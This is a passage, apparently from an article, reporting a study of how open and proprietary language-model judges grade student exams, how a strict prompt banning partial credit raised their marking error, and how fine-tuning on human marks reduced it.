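| Qwen3-Coder-480B | open | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open | 3.14 | 9.82 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | open | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | open | 5.66 | 21.02 | 5.60 | 18.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open | 7.31 | 26.04 | 13.16 | 29.58 |

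With the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-Coder-480B had equal error on the first exam. The strict preamble tripled one model's error and barely changed the other's. GLM-4-32B was more accurate than Claude Opus 5 with the ordinary prompt, but its error was almost twice as large as Claude's with the strict one. In both pairs, the errors with the ordinary prompt did not predict how the judges would compare with the strict one.

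Every proprietary judge stayed in the acceptable range with the strict preamble, though most became noticeably less accurate. Many of the open models date from 2024 or early 2025, while most of the proprietary ones are newer. The test also left out stronger open judges such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It therefore establishes a serious weakness in these 17 models, but doesn't show that open-weight judges generally share it.

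### Why harshness sometimes helped

The second exam was for a machine learning course with 1,038 students at the same university. The human graders differed by 5.13 points, so the researchers set the limit of the acceptable range at 15.7 points, again about three times that difference. The strict preamble pushed four open models out of this range. It made ten of the 17 models worse and the other seven better.

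These seven had been marking the second exam too generously, and the preamble partly corrected this. The improvement was luck, since the preamble halved Qwen2.5-72B's error on this exam but had tripled it on the first. Leniency could be as harmful as strictness. The only proprietary configuration to leave the acceptable range was Gemini Flash-Lite with a lenient prompt on the second exam, where it over-marked students by almost 18 marks on average.

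To find out which words raised the error on the first exam, the researchers tested the prompt's sentences separately on three models. Calling the judge harsh raised the error by less than two points. Banning partial credit was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B give almost everyone zero. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the instruction to give the lowest defensible mark raised the error more than the ban did. Changing "harsh" to "fair" while keeping both instructions left Mistral's error at 25.05, so the instructions to withhold credit caused the increase and the tone hardly mattered.

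The reason for this reaction is less clear. One possible reason is that the ban contradicts a marking scheme that awards partial credit. Another is that a judge that can't see the code's output has to guess whether it runs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave one student 0 out of 12 on a question for which both human graders had given full marks, while its written explanation listed credits adding up to 10. A conflict between instructions would explain that case, but removing the itemised list of marks from the prompt, which should have eased the conflict, increased the error in all five models the researchers tried.

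Having the judge mark each item in the marking scheme separately didn't reliably help either, as only one of four affected models returned to the acceptable range.

Training on human marks worked much better. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams. The errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 on first-exam students held out of training, while the human graders differed by 2.83 on the same students. Three harsh preambles raised the trained models' errors by at most 0.32 on either exam, but a lenient one raised one model's error by 1.8 points on the second exam.

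Training on only the second exam also reduced the average error on the first, from 5.54 to 3.57, while training on the first exam reduced it to 1.90. To get the full benefit, a university would still need people to mark part of each new exam.
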